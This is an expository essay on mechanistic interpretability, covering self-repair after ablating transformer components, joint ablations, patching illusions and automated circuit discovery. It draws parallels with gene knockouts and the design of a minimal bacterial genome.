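To measure how much a network makes up for a missing part, researchers compare two quantities. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the head and let all later components respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

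$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 logits directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Self-repair is then −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4 logits, so the rest of the model has made up 70% of the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found repair on about this scale in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one whole layer at a time. For most prompts and layers, total effects were smaller than direct effects, although they had expected them to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also break later ones. When they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, for example, those of layer 20 contributed more to the answer.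 In the middle layers, such compensation restored roughly 70% of the lost logits. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for repair, although it may have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. In several model families, ablating many of the heads in later layers triggered some self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the prediction improved when the head was removed. A figure like 70% is therefore an average over very different cases and a poor basis for correcting the result of a single ablation.

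### Where the missing logits come from

Part of the repair is arithmetic. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. This step is called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

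Suppose the correct token's logit was 15, the head contributed 2.0 of it, and S/S′ is 1.04. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.04 × 15 − 1.04 × 2.0 = −1.48 rather than −2.0. The difference counts as 0.52 logits of self-repair, although no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling amounted to about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this number as a rough guide. Zero ablation can distort the scale the most. Zeroing one head in the last layer of a small model, where only rescaling could compensate, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it.

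A later component may also have been cancelling part of the head's output before the ablation. If a head adds 2.0 logits and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 1.4, removing the head removes both effects. The logit falls by 0.6, which is the head's net effect in the intact model. The formula again gives 1.4 logits of self-repair, even though no component has started compensating for the missing head. This circuit is an incoherent feed-forward loop, because the head raises the token's logit directly and lowers it through the neuron.

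Rushing and Nanda found many neurons of this kind. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, though the neurons responsible varied between prompts. Similarly, when the name movers in GPT-2 small stop promoting "Mary", the negative name movers suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to the negative name movers.

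The rest of the repair in that task includes heads that had no large negative effect before the ablation and begin to support the answer afterwards. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, the signal is missing too, and a later head does the job. To support this, they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. But induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have such substitutes, so the idea probably applies to only some of what heads do.

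### Newer models

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has one simple explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models released in 2024, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons gradually instead of deleting it. A dose λ of +1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, −1 sets it to the value it has on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 sets it halfway between the two.

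The usual ablations also apply doses on this scale, but researchers don't choose their size. In the earlier example with outputs of 9 and 11, mean ablation applies a dose of 0, while zero ablation applies a dose of +10 on "Mary" prompts and −10 on "John" prompts.

If later components worked like emergency generators, they would do nothing until the signal became weak enough and then switch on. Ahmad and colleagues found that their contributions mostly followed a straight line instead:

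$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\,\lambda$$

"Own" is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is the slope of its response to them, which is fixed. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. It normally opposes the core neurons' signal, and opposes it less as the signal fades. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses to two others fairly well. In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, seven of the ten testable heads followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

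This makes it hard to think of most self-repair as an emergency response. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ in the whole model. The lines also hold only within the normal range of the signal, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small didn't fit. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, though the two studies used different models, tasks and measures.

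Cancellation is also common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it. But this correction can't account for all self-repair, because it was missing from GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first found backup heads.

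Backup may matter more as the damage grows. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated increasing numbers of heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. With ten of them removed, GPT-2 XL recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from components other than the known suppressing heads. With twenty or more removed, those components contributed at least twice as much as reduced suppression did.

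### How this differs from compensation in animals

A zebrafish with a faulty gene increases its production of related proteins, and a finch that has lost a brain area needs a day or two to sing normally again. In an ablated language model, by contrast, the weights stay fixed, no component becomes more plentiful, and the whole response happens within one forward pass, so the thousandth run gives the same result as the first. An experiment like the one on finches would require more training after the ablation so that the weights could adapt.

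Duplicated genes in yeast and the quick recovery of a movement plan in mice are closer parallels. But the backup in yeast is a second copy of the gene, and in mice it is the matching area on the other side of the brain. In a language model, a component that normally opposes the answer helps just by opposing it less.

The effect on the zebrafish's vessels depended on how researchers disabled the gene. Likewise, the effect of ablating part of a model depends on whether researchers replace its activity with zero, an average or its activity on another prompt. An ablation result is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement.

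### Removing several parts at once

Researchers can look for epistasis in a network by ablating two or more components together, much as geneticists do with a double knockout. When effects are measured in logits, the natural prediction for the joint effect is the sum of the single effects. Adding differences in logits is the same as multiplying odds, so this prediction resembles the geneticists' multiplication rule.

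*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) tested the effect of removing pairs of units from a small network that recognises digits. When both units of one pair were removed, the network misclassified more than half of the examples of one digit, although it classified those same examples correctly when either unit was removed alone. Testing units one at a time would have missed almost all of this damage.

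In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed groups of heads from the circuit for names. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on their prompts. Removing the name movers and the eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

As in yeast, testing every possible group would be expensive: even GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues instead remove a known set of heads S and then test each remaining head u by ablating it as well:

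$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S \text{ intact}$$

A head gets a high score if it matters only after the name movers are gone, and zero if it matters equally either way. The method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablations and 50% for guessing. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depended on which heads they removed and not just on the amount of damage.

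The method's weakness is that a researcher must already know the main heads. It also performed worse outside this circuit. In 11 of 12 further tests, its scores agreed with a direct measurement of repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected were better than random heads at completing a circuit for repeated text, but in three of those models, the next-strongest induction heads were at least as good.

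Removing groups can also reveal that a circuit that seems complete is missing parts. Wang and colleagues removed sets of heads from both their circuit and the full model and compared the results. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads affected the two similarly, but a search for the worst sets found some that made them differ by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference between the names. These sets mixed heads of several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed five induction heads, then the rest of a large group they belong to, then the whole group, and found that the first two effects didn't sum to the third. It interprets this as redundancy, but its comparison for the largest model is weak because half of the 443 control heads came from the group itself.

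"Redundancy" now refers to two opposite results. Removing the name movers and their backups together did more damage than their separate effects predicted. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. It describes earlier tests of 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, in which the joint effect was consistently smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Geneticists would call the first result negative epistasis, which is characteristic of a backup, and the second positive epistasis. The smaller joint effect shows that the two features' influences overlap, but not that one can replace the other.

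### Redundancy or an artefact?

Ablation puts a network into states that perhaps no input could produce. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair in models served a purpose, but became more cautious when they found that some of it was only rescaling. McGrath and colleagues point out that this kind of damage never occurs when a model is in use, so a dedicated backup would waste parameters. They suggest that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favor robust networks, but nobody had tested this when they proposed it.

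Still, the response of later heads helps preserve the logit difference after an ablation. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze the eight known backups at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Rescaling didn't create the backups' signal either, because the method identified them even more reliably, 98% of the time, when Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed.

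Repair does not require complete deletion. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found it after storing the weights of some heads at very low precision, which damages the heads but leaves them running. Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers copying names in more general text, with nothing removed.

So the rescaling is largely an artefact of the method, while the counterweights and substitute heads are part of how the intact network works. But the evidence doesn't support the purpose that the word "backup" implies. A head that copies names in other sentences will copy one here if the signal that usually suppresses it is missing, whether or not training favoured it as a spare. The robustness could be a by-product, like many of yeast's feed-forward loops.

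### When patching finds too much

Self-repair can make an important part look dispensable. Patching can make the opposite mistake when researchers copy only one direction within a component's activity instead of all of it. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and demonstrate it with a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and then computes

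$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The signal passes through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The value h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always zero. Suppose we run the network with x = 1 and patch in activity from a run with x = 5, along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch splits this difference equally, raising h₁ and h₂ by 2 each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h₃, although h₃ hasn't changed.

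They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They ran an automatic search for a single direction that encodes the position of the names, first in an MLP layer that contributes little to the circuit and then in the residual stream. They patched each direction with and without its disconnected part. A reduction of more than 100% means that, on average, the patched model scored the wrong name higher than the correct one.

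| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, even though replacing the whole layer had almost none. Most of the direction's effect depended on activity that can't reach the output.

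Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as a normal result of how networks spread information over many units. They also applied the test to h₃, the correct direction in the toy network. Without the disconnected part of h₃, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right explanation.

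The 1.8 depends on whether the vector is rescaled after its disconnected part is removed. Removing that part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues patched with it at the shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a unit vector, and rescaling the correct direction to unit length gives 5 again. The misleading diagonal also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's 1.8. The test therefore can't identify the bad direction in this network under either convention. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the toy example's labels are artificial, because rotating the axes gives the diagonal the role of h₃.

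The argument therefore depends on results from the real model. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since their own studies have reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components share the signal, so one can matter without flipping the answer by itself. The MLP layer could also really contain two routes for the signal that normally cancel out, which patching one direction separates, but they find this implausible because, by their argument, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then need such a pair. They trust the direction in the residual stream more, because it lies where the known circuit passes the position signal and keeps most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed.

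## Pruning down to what is needed

If two parts of a system can each do the same job, deleting either one alone does no harm, so testing parts one at a time makes both look unnecessary. The parts that these tests identify as necessary may therefore be too few to build a working system. Pruning avoids this problem by keeping earlier deletions in place while testing later ones, so the parts that remain are sufficient. Neuroscientists also use "pruning" for the developing brain's removal of surplus connections between neurons, but here it means a method researchers apply to a finished system to learn what it needs.

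### Building the smallest bacterial genome

In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues wanted a cell simple enough that they could work out what every gene does. They started with a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which has 901 genes, about a fifth as many as *E. coli*. Mycoplasmas live as parasites in mammals and have already lost many genes they don't need there. The team designed a smaller genome, made its DNA chemically, and put it into a cell of a related species, where it replaced the cell's own genome.

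To decide which genes to leave out, the team used transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves at random and disrupt whatever gene they land in. If cells survive with a transposon in a gene, the gene looks dispensable. The first design, based on such data and published knowledge of what bacteria need, left out 440 genes. The team divided the genome into eight segments and tested each redesigned segment in a cell whose other seven segments came from the original. Only one of the eight produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

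The transposon data was part of the trouble because it came from cells that had only just formed colonies. A cell can form a colony even if it has lost a gene that it needs in order to grow well. The team therefore ran a larger survey and checked the pooled cells again after growing them for more than 40 generations. By then, faster-growing cells had replaced those with certain disrupted genes. The results divided the genes into 240 essential, 432 nonessential, and 229 "quasi-essential" ones, which a cell can survive without but needs for robust growth. Four of the quasi-essential genes make a transporter for nucleosides, which are building blocks of DNA and RNA. The team had left it out of the first design because a database listed it as a sugar transporter.

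The next design kept the quasi-essential genes and removed about 90% of the nonessential ones. All eight segments now worked when the team tested them one at a time, although cells with one of them grew slowly until the team restored a piece of control DNA deleted by mistake. But a cell with all eight reduced segments could not survive.

Hutchison and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of genes that could each do the same essential job. If one gene is in segment 2 and the other is in segment 5, a cell with only one of those segments reduced survives because it still has one of the genes. A cell with both segments reduced has neither gene and dies. This is synthetic lethality, as in yeast, and the team called it their biggest design challenge.

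To get around this, the team repeated the survey in a partly reduced cell. This living cell combined four reduced segments with four original ones, and some genes that had been nonessential were essential or quasi-essential in it. From this result and further deletions, the team identified 26 genes as candidates to put back. After more revisions, they had a working cell with 516 genes. Another round of deletions produced syn3.0, which has 473 genes and doubles about every three hours instead of every hour.

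Whether a gene is dispensable depends on which other genes the cell still has. The order of deletions can affect the result, because deleting one gene of a redundant pair makes the other essential. A different team could therefore have reached a different minimal genome from the same starting cell. The first design, which relied on existing knowledge, was also a poor prediction of what the cell needed. It lacked 111 of the genes in syn3.0 and kept 100 that turned out to be unnecessary.

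### A working cell that nobody fully understood

The team couldn't assign a specific function to 149 of the 473 genes. For 84 of them, they could say roughly what kind of protein the gene makes, such as a transporter, but not what it transports. For the other 65, they couldn't say even that. Nearly every gene in syn3.0 is there because the cell dies or grows badly without it, so the team had strong evidence that most of the 149 matter, but almost none about why.

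Ten years later, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that biologists still don't know the function of about 15% of the proteins. The paper uses computer-predicted protein structures to propose functions for roughly a quarter of these. Several resemble parts of bacterial immune systems, which is surprising in a cell that researchers stripped down to live in a laboratory flask. Another essential protein resembles a pump that moves fats from one side of the cell membrane to the other. The cell seems to have a second such pump, also essential, and nobody knows why it would need both. These predictions are based on similarity and still need to be tested by experiment.

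The minimum of 473 genes also depends on the growth medium, which contained plenty of glucose and supplied almost all the small molecules a cell needs. The team kept all 15 genes for taking up and breaking down glucose, and removed 34 of the 36 for other carbon sources. A cell in a poorer medium would need more genes.

The choice of function also mattered. The team selected for growth, and syn3.0 grows, but its cultures contain long segmented filaments and large bubble-like bodies instead of mostly single round cells. In *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell*, Pelletier, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied a version with 19 more genes that looks and divides normally. Restoring normal shape and division required seven of the 19 together. Two were known cell division genes, one makes an enzyme whose target is unknown, and four make membrane proteins of unknown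 function. According to JCVI, the institute where much of the work took place, finding the seven took years of adding genes back singly and in groups. None of the seven is essential for growth alone, so a researcher who wanted to know how this bacterium divides, but pruned only for growth, would have removed genes it needs to divide normally.

### Pruning a model of immune recognition

Biologists can also prune a mathematical model of a cell instead of the cell itself. In *Untangling the hairball*, Proulx-Giraldeau, Rademaker and François (2017) did this with models of how T cells, a type of immune cell, recognise foreign molecules. Foreign molecules stay attached to a T cell's receptors slightly longer than the body's own molecules do. The cell must respond to a few foreign molecules and ignore a large number of the body's own, so its response has to depend on the binding time, τ, but not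 on the number of molecules present, L.

The researchers expressed this requirement as a score, the mutual information between the model's output and τ, which is high if the output reveals τ whatever the value of L. Their program makes each parameter ten times larger or smaller, alone and in pairs, and recalculates the score each time. Among the changes that don't lower the score, it picks one that changes the score least and pushes the parameter or pair involved to zero or infinity, which removes it from the model. The program repeats this until any further removal would lower the score.

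The largest model they tried has 21 equations with about a hundred terms, too many for anyone to follow by hand. After pruning and some final adjustment, three variables were enough to describe how the output is controlled. Let C be a molecular complex whose amount rises with L. C increases S, the active form of an enzyme called SHP-1, and is also the raw material for another complex, D, which S breaks down. In simplified notation,

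$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \lambda C - \mu S, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = \varphi C - \gamma S D$$

Once the levels settle, S = λC/μ. Putting this into the second equation gives

$$D = \frac{\varphi C}{\gamma S} = \frac{\varphi \mu}{\gamma \lambda}$$

C cancels out, so D no longer depends on the number of molecules. A later step multiplies by τ, so the output depends only on binding time. This circuit is an incoherent feed-forward loop, because C produces D directly and destroys it through S. Biologists who looked at the wiring of such models had described SHP-1's role as feedback.

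On other runs with the same starting model, the program found a different mechanism, in which SHP-1 ties up nearly all the receptors and a feedback loop holds C itself at a constant level. Both reduced models perform the chosen function and depend on SHP-1, so pruning alone can't determine which of them a real T cell uses. Proulx-Giraldeau and colleagues cite experiments in mice that fit the feed-forward version, but they don't exclude the other.

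The program removed an amplifying feedback loop early in both cases. T cells may well need that loop, but the program scored models only on how well their response distinguishes binding times, not on how strong it is. The reduced model also isn't simply a part of the original, because the program got stuck until the researchers let it separately vary some reaction rates that the original treats as equal. In a simpler test, they started with networks that didn't perform the desired function at all and made them perform it just by removing parameters. So a pruned system can be good at a function because of the pruning itself, which matters for anyone who prunes a neural network and then measures how well the remainder performs.

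### How automated circuit discovery works

Interpretability researchers found the name circuit in GPT-2 small by hand, over many separate experiments. Conmy and colleagues automated much of this work in 2023 with a program called ACDC, which prunes a model's computation graph one edge at a time:

1. The researcher supplies prompts for a task, each with a corrupted partner that calls for a different answer. The program runs the model on both and stores the activity of every component.
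2. Starting at the output and working backwards, it takes each edge in turn and replaces the signal on that edge with the signal from the corrupted run.
3. It compares the next-token probabilities with those of the full model. If the match has become worse by less than a set threshold, it leaves the edge out for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.
4. When it reaches the input, the edges still in place are the circuit.

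ACDC measures the match with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where pᵢ is the full model's probability for token i and qᵢ is the pruned model's. D is zero if the two agree exactly. One of the test tasks was to complete a phrase like "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

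Testing every edge takes a run of the model each time, which is slow for large models. Gradient-based methods estimate all the effects at once. A gradient says how much the result would change if a signal changed by a tiny amount, and a program can calculate the gradients for every edge in one backward sweep through the model. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, gives the edge from component u to component v the score

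$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

Here z_u is u's output on the real prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∂L/∂v is the gradient of the performance measure L with respect to v's input. The program averages this gradient over m points along the path from the corrupted prompt x′ to the real prompt x. It then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

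Averaging over several points helps with redundant parts. Suppose two components a and b both equal 1 on the real prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is

$$y = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

Either component alone is enough to keep y at 1. On the real prompt the sum is 2, so a tiny change in a or b doesn't change y, and both gradients are zero. A method that used only those gradients would discard both components and lose the behaviour, as Hutchison and colleagues did when they combined their eight segments. EAP-IG also measures the gradients at points in between. Over the first half of the path the sum is below 1 and each gradient is 1, while over the second half each is 0. Each gradient averages one half, so EAP-IG keeps both components.

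If ACDC tested a first, it would remove it, since nothing changes, and would then have to keep b. If it tested b first, it would keep a instead. Either circuit works, but neither shows that a backup exists. The two programs return different circuits for this network, though neither has made an error, because ACDC looks for a set of parts that is enough and the other program looks for the parts that contribute.

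### Scoring a circuit

Researchers judge a circuit mainly by its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit, run with the rest of the network ablated, reproduces the full network's behaviour. A common way to express it is

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where m is a measure of performance, such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and "nothing" means that the researchers have ablated every component. If the full model's logit difference is 3.5, the circuit's is 3.1, and ablating everything gives −0.5, then F is 3.6/4.0, or 90%.

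The formula can mislead both when averaged over prompts and when applied to a single prompt. A circuit whose logit difference is 2 too high on half of the prompts and 2 too low on the other half has a perfect average, although it doesn't match the full model on any prompt. On a single prompt, the score can become absurd if the denominator is small. If the full model's logit difference is 0.1 and ablating everything gives 0, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.5 scores 500%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that a circuit with a good overall score can score terribly on individual prompts, and argues that this often results from how the score is defined, not from a defect in the circuit.

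How researchers ablate the rest of the network makes a larger difference. Miller and colleagues showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that a circuit's score can depend substantially on choices that look like technical details, such as the value that replaces the missing activity and whether researchers ablate components or edges. If they ablate components, those in the circuit can still send their real outputs to each other along routes that the circuit diagram doesn't contain. Ablating edges blocks those routes, so it is a harder test of the same diagram.

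Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. In the name circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues' mean ablation preserved the grammar, so the ablated parts of the network still supplied the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only had to supply which name. Replacing the activity with zeros would have removed the grammar too, and a circuit would have needed more parts to pass.

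The average activation used in ablation is like a bacterium's growth medium. It supplies information about grammar, so the circuit can omit the heads that compute it. Biologists wouldn't call a genome minimal without naming the medium, and a faithfulness score likewise needs to be reported with the ablation method. A comparison between two circuits means little unless the ablation was the same for both.

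### Many circuits in one network

Even with all of these choices fixed, a network may contain several circuits that pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that a computer could check every candidate explanation. In all of their experiments, more than one explanation met the usual standards. Several circuits could reproduce the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network, they again found that several algorithms fitted, and that the same algorithm could fit in more than one place.

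It's easy to see how one circuit can have two interpretations. Take a network with inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, that computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x+y), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x+y-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

and answers "yes" if the output is above one half. It answers "yes" when exactly one input is 1. One description is that h₁ counts the ones and h₂ triggers a correction when there are two. Another is that h₁ means "at least one", h₂ means "both", and the answer is "at least one but not both". Both descriptions predict every answer correctly. They still do if a researcher takes h₁ from one input and h₂ from another, so the usual swapping experiments can't separate them. But someone who wanted to reuse h₁ to report the number of ones would need to know that it is a count.

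Méloux and colleagues could check everything only because their networks were tiny, and nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model. Larger networks with more redundancy probably have at least as many alternative explanations. One possible response they discuss is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. This would eliminate some candidates, but both descriptions in the example above would probably survive.

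In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to test whether two models work the same way without describing how either works. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. If two models work the same way, the activity inside one should resemble the activity in the other's variants about as much as in its own. On the task with names, where earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

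This fits the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share training data and much of their design, either of which could make their activity similar. The more convincing evidence comes from a small task for which Sun and Toneva wrote the algorithms themselves. The method also needs the circuit as an input, so the test depends on how well the circuit was pruned. If the circuit is missing a part, altering the "irrelevant" components changes the algorithm.

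### Circuits that change with the prompts

Researchers usually find a circuit with one set of prompts and one group of settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), also led by Méloux, treats the result as an estimate and asks how much it varies. In a Llama model, two changes to the settings of EAP-IG on the task with years were enough to produce a nearly separate circuit. One was to combine the scores from different prompts with a median instead of a sum, and the other was to change what replaces the ablated activity. The new circuit's Jaccard similarity to the reference circuit was 0.086. This is the number of edges that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in at least one:

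$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If both circuits had 100 edges, a value of 0.086 would mean that they shared about 16. On the task with names, two variants of the method had a similarity of 0.071, which would be about 13 shared edges out of 100. Two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,000 would share 0.3 on average. The variants are clearly picking up something in common, but two people who each drew and labelled one of these circuits would be describing mostly different edges.

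The circuits also changed markedly when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. This could be because the method is noisy or because the model handles differently worded prompts in different ways. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* separates the two. Some variation appears when researchers draw a new batch of prompts of the same type. This is noise, and a modified method called CEAP reduces it substantially. Rephrasing causes further variation because prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits, and better statistics won't remove it. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, a single circuit that covers a whole task is probably hard to find, according to the paper.

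The genes that yeast needs change with its food, and biologists list them for each condition instead of concluding that the knockout method is broken. A circuit for "choosing the right name" may similarly be a collection of circuits for particular sentence patterns, and the single published circuit describes the patterns its discoverers happened to use.

### A guarantee of stability

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) deals with the noise by voting. Its procedure works with any discovery method. It deletes each example from the data set with probability p, runs the method on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if more than a fraction v of the runs include it, and stays out if more than v exclude it. Otherwise the procedure abstains and leaves the component out as unreliable.

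The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone changes r examples. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all the changed examples, and then the change can't matter. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above v keeps a majority as long as v − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - v)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

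For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and v = 0.95, so r is 1 and the guarantee covers a change to one example. The largest r they report is 59, which with the same v would require deleting about 99% of the examples in every run. That is practical only with a large data set.

Their theorem slightly overstates what the formula guarantees. It says that the decision about each certified component stays the same, but the formula guarantees only that most runs will still agree with that decision. For example, a method might drop a certain component whenever one odd image is in the data. Without that image, every run includes the component. After someone adds the image, only the 60% of runs that happen to delete the image include the component. This is still a majority, but it's below 95%, so the procedure would now abstain and the circuit would shrink.

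The practical results don't depend on this point. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were as accurate as those from plain EAP-IG with 58% fewer edges on the task with names and 75% fewer on the task with years. When the researchers repeated the search using unusual images of the same objects, the certified circuits also overlapped more with the originals than uncertified ones did on most data sets. Voting evidently removes many edges that were there by chance. However, although the certified circuit for names is more stable, it still has about 4,000 edges, or 13% of the model's total, which is too many to read as a diagram.

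The results for image classifiers need more careful interpretation. Anani and colleagues built a separate circuit for each of 100 classes and measured its accuracy on images of that class. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to be difficult, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, while the full network was right only 7% of the time. A circuit that succeeds where the full network fails is not a faithful explanation of that network. For example, removing everything unrelated to crocodiles makes the network more likely to answer "crocodile". The crocodile circuit is tested only on images of crocodiles, so it would score 100% even if it gave that answer to every image.

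For the class "digital watch", the certified neurons responded to watch faces, while many of those the procedure abstained on, and so dropped, responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement, because a wrist isn't part of a watch. But if the full network partly relies on wrists to recognise watches, an explanation of the network should include them, especially if it will be used to predict when the network fails. The procedure pruned the network toward the concept a person had in mind, much as Proulx-Giraldeau's program pruned networks until they could perform a new function.

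### Training a network that is easy to prune

Some researchers train networks to be sparse from the start instead of pruning ordinary ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set most of a transformer's weights to exactly zero, repeatedly keeping only the largest ones during training. The model therefore has to work with only a few connections per neuron.

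They then pruned the models on simple tasks, many of them involving computer code. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit is short enough to describe in full. One early neuron detects quotation marks of any kind, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

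On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well. Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating only the circuit, and performance collapsed. This test is useful because a circuit can be sufficient for a task even when backups outside it can do the same job. The small circuits in the sparse models seem to have no such backups, at least for these tasks.

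For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes its predictions worse. Larger models improve the trade-off between accurate predictions and readable circuits, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Current language models have far more weights than that, and the tasks studied were correspondingly simple. Nobody knows whether circuits for harder behaviour would remain small.

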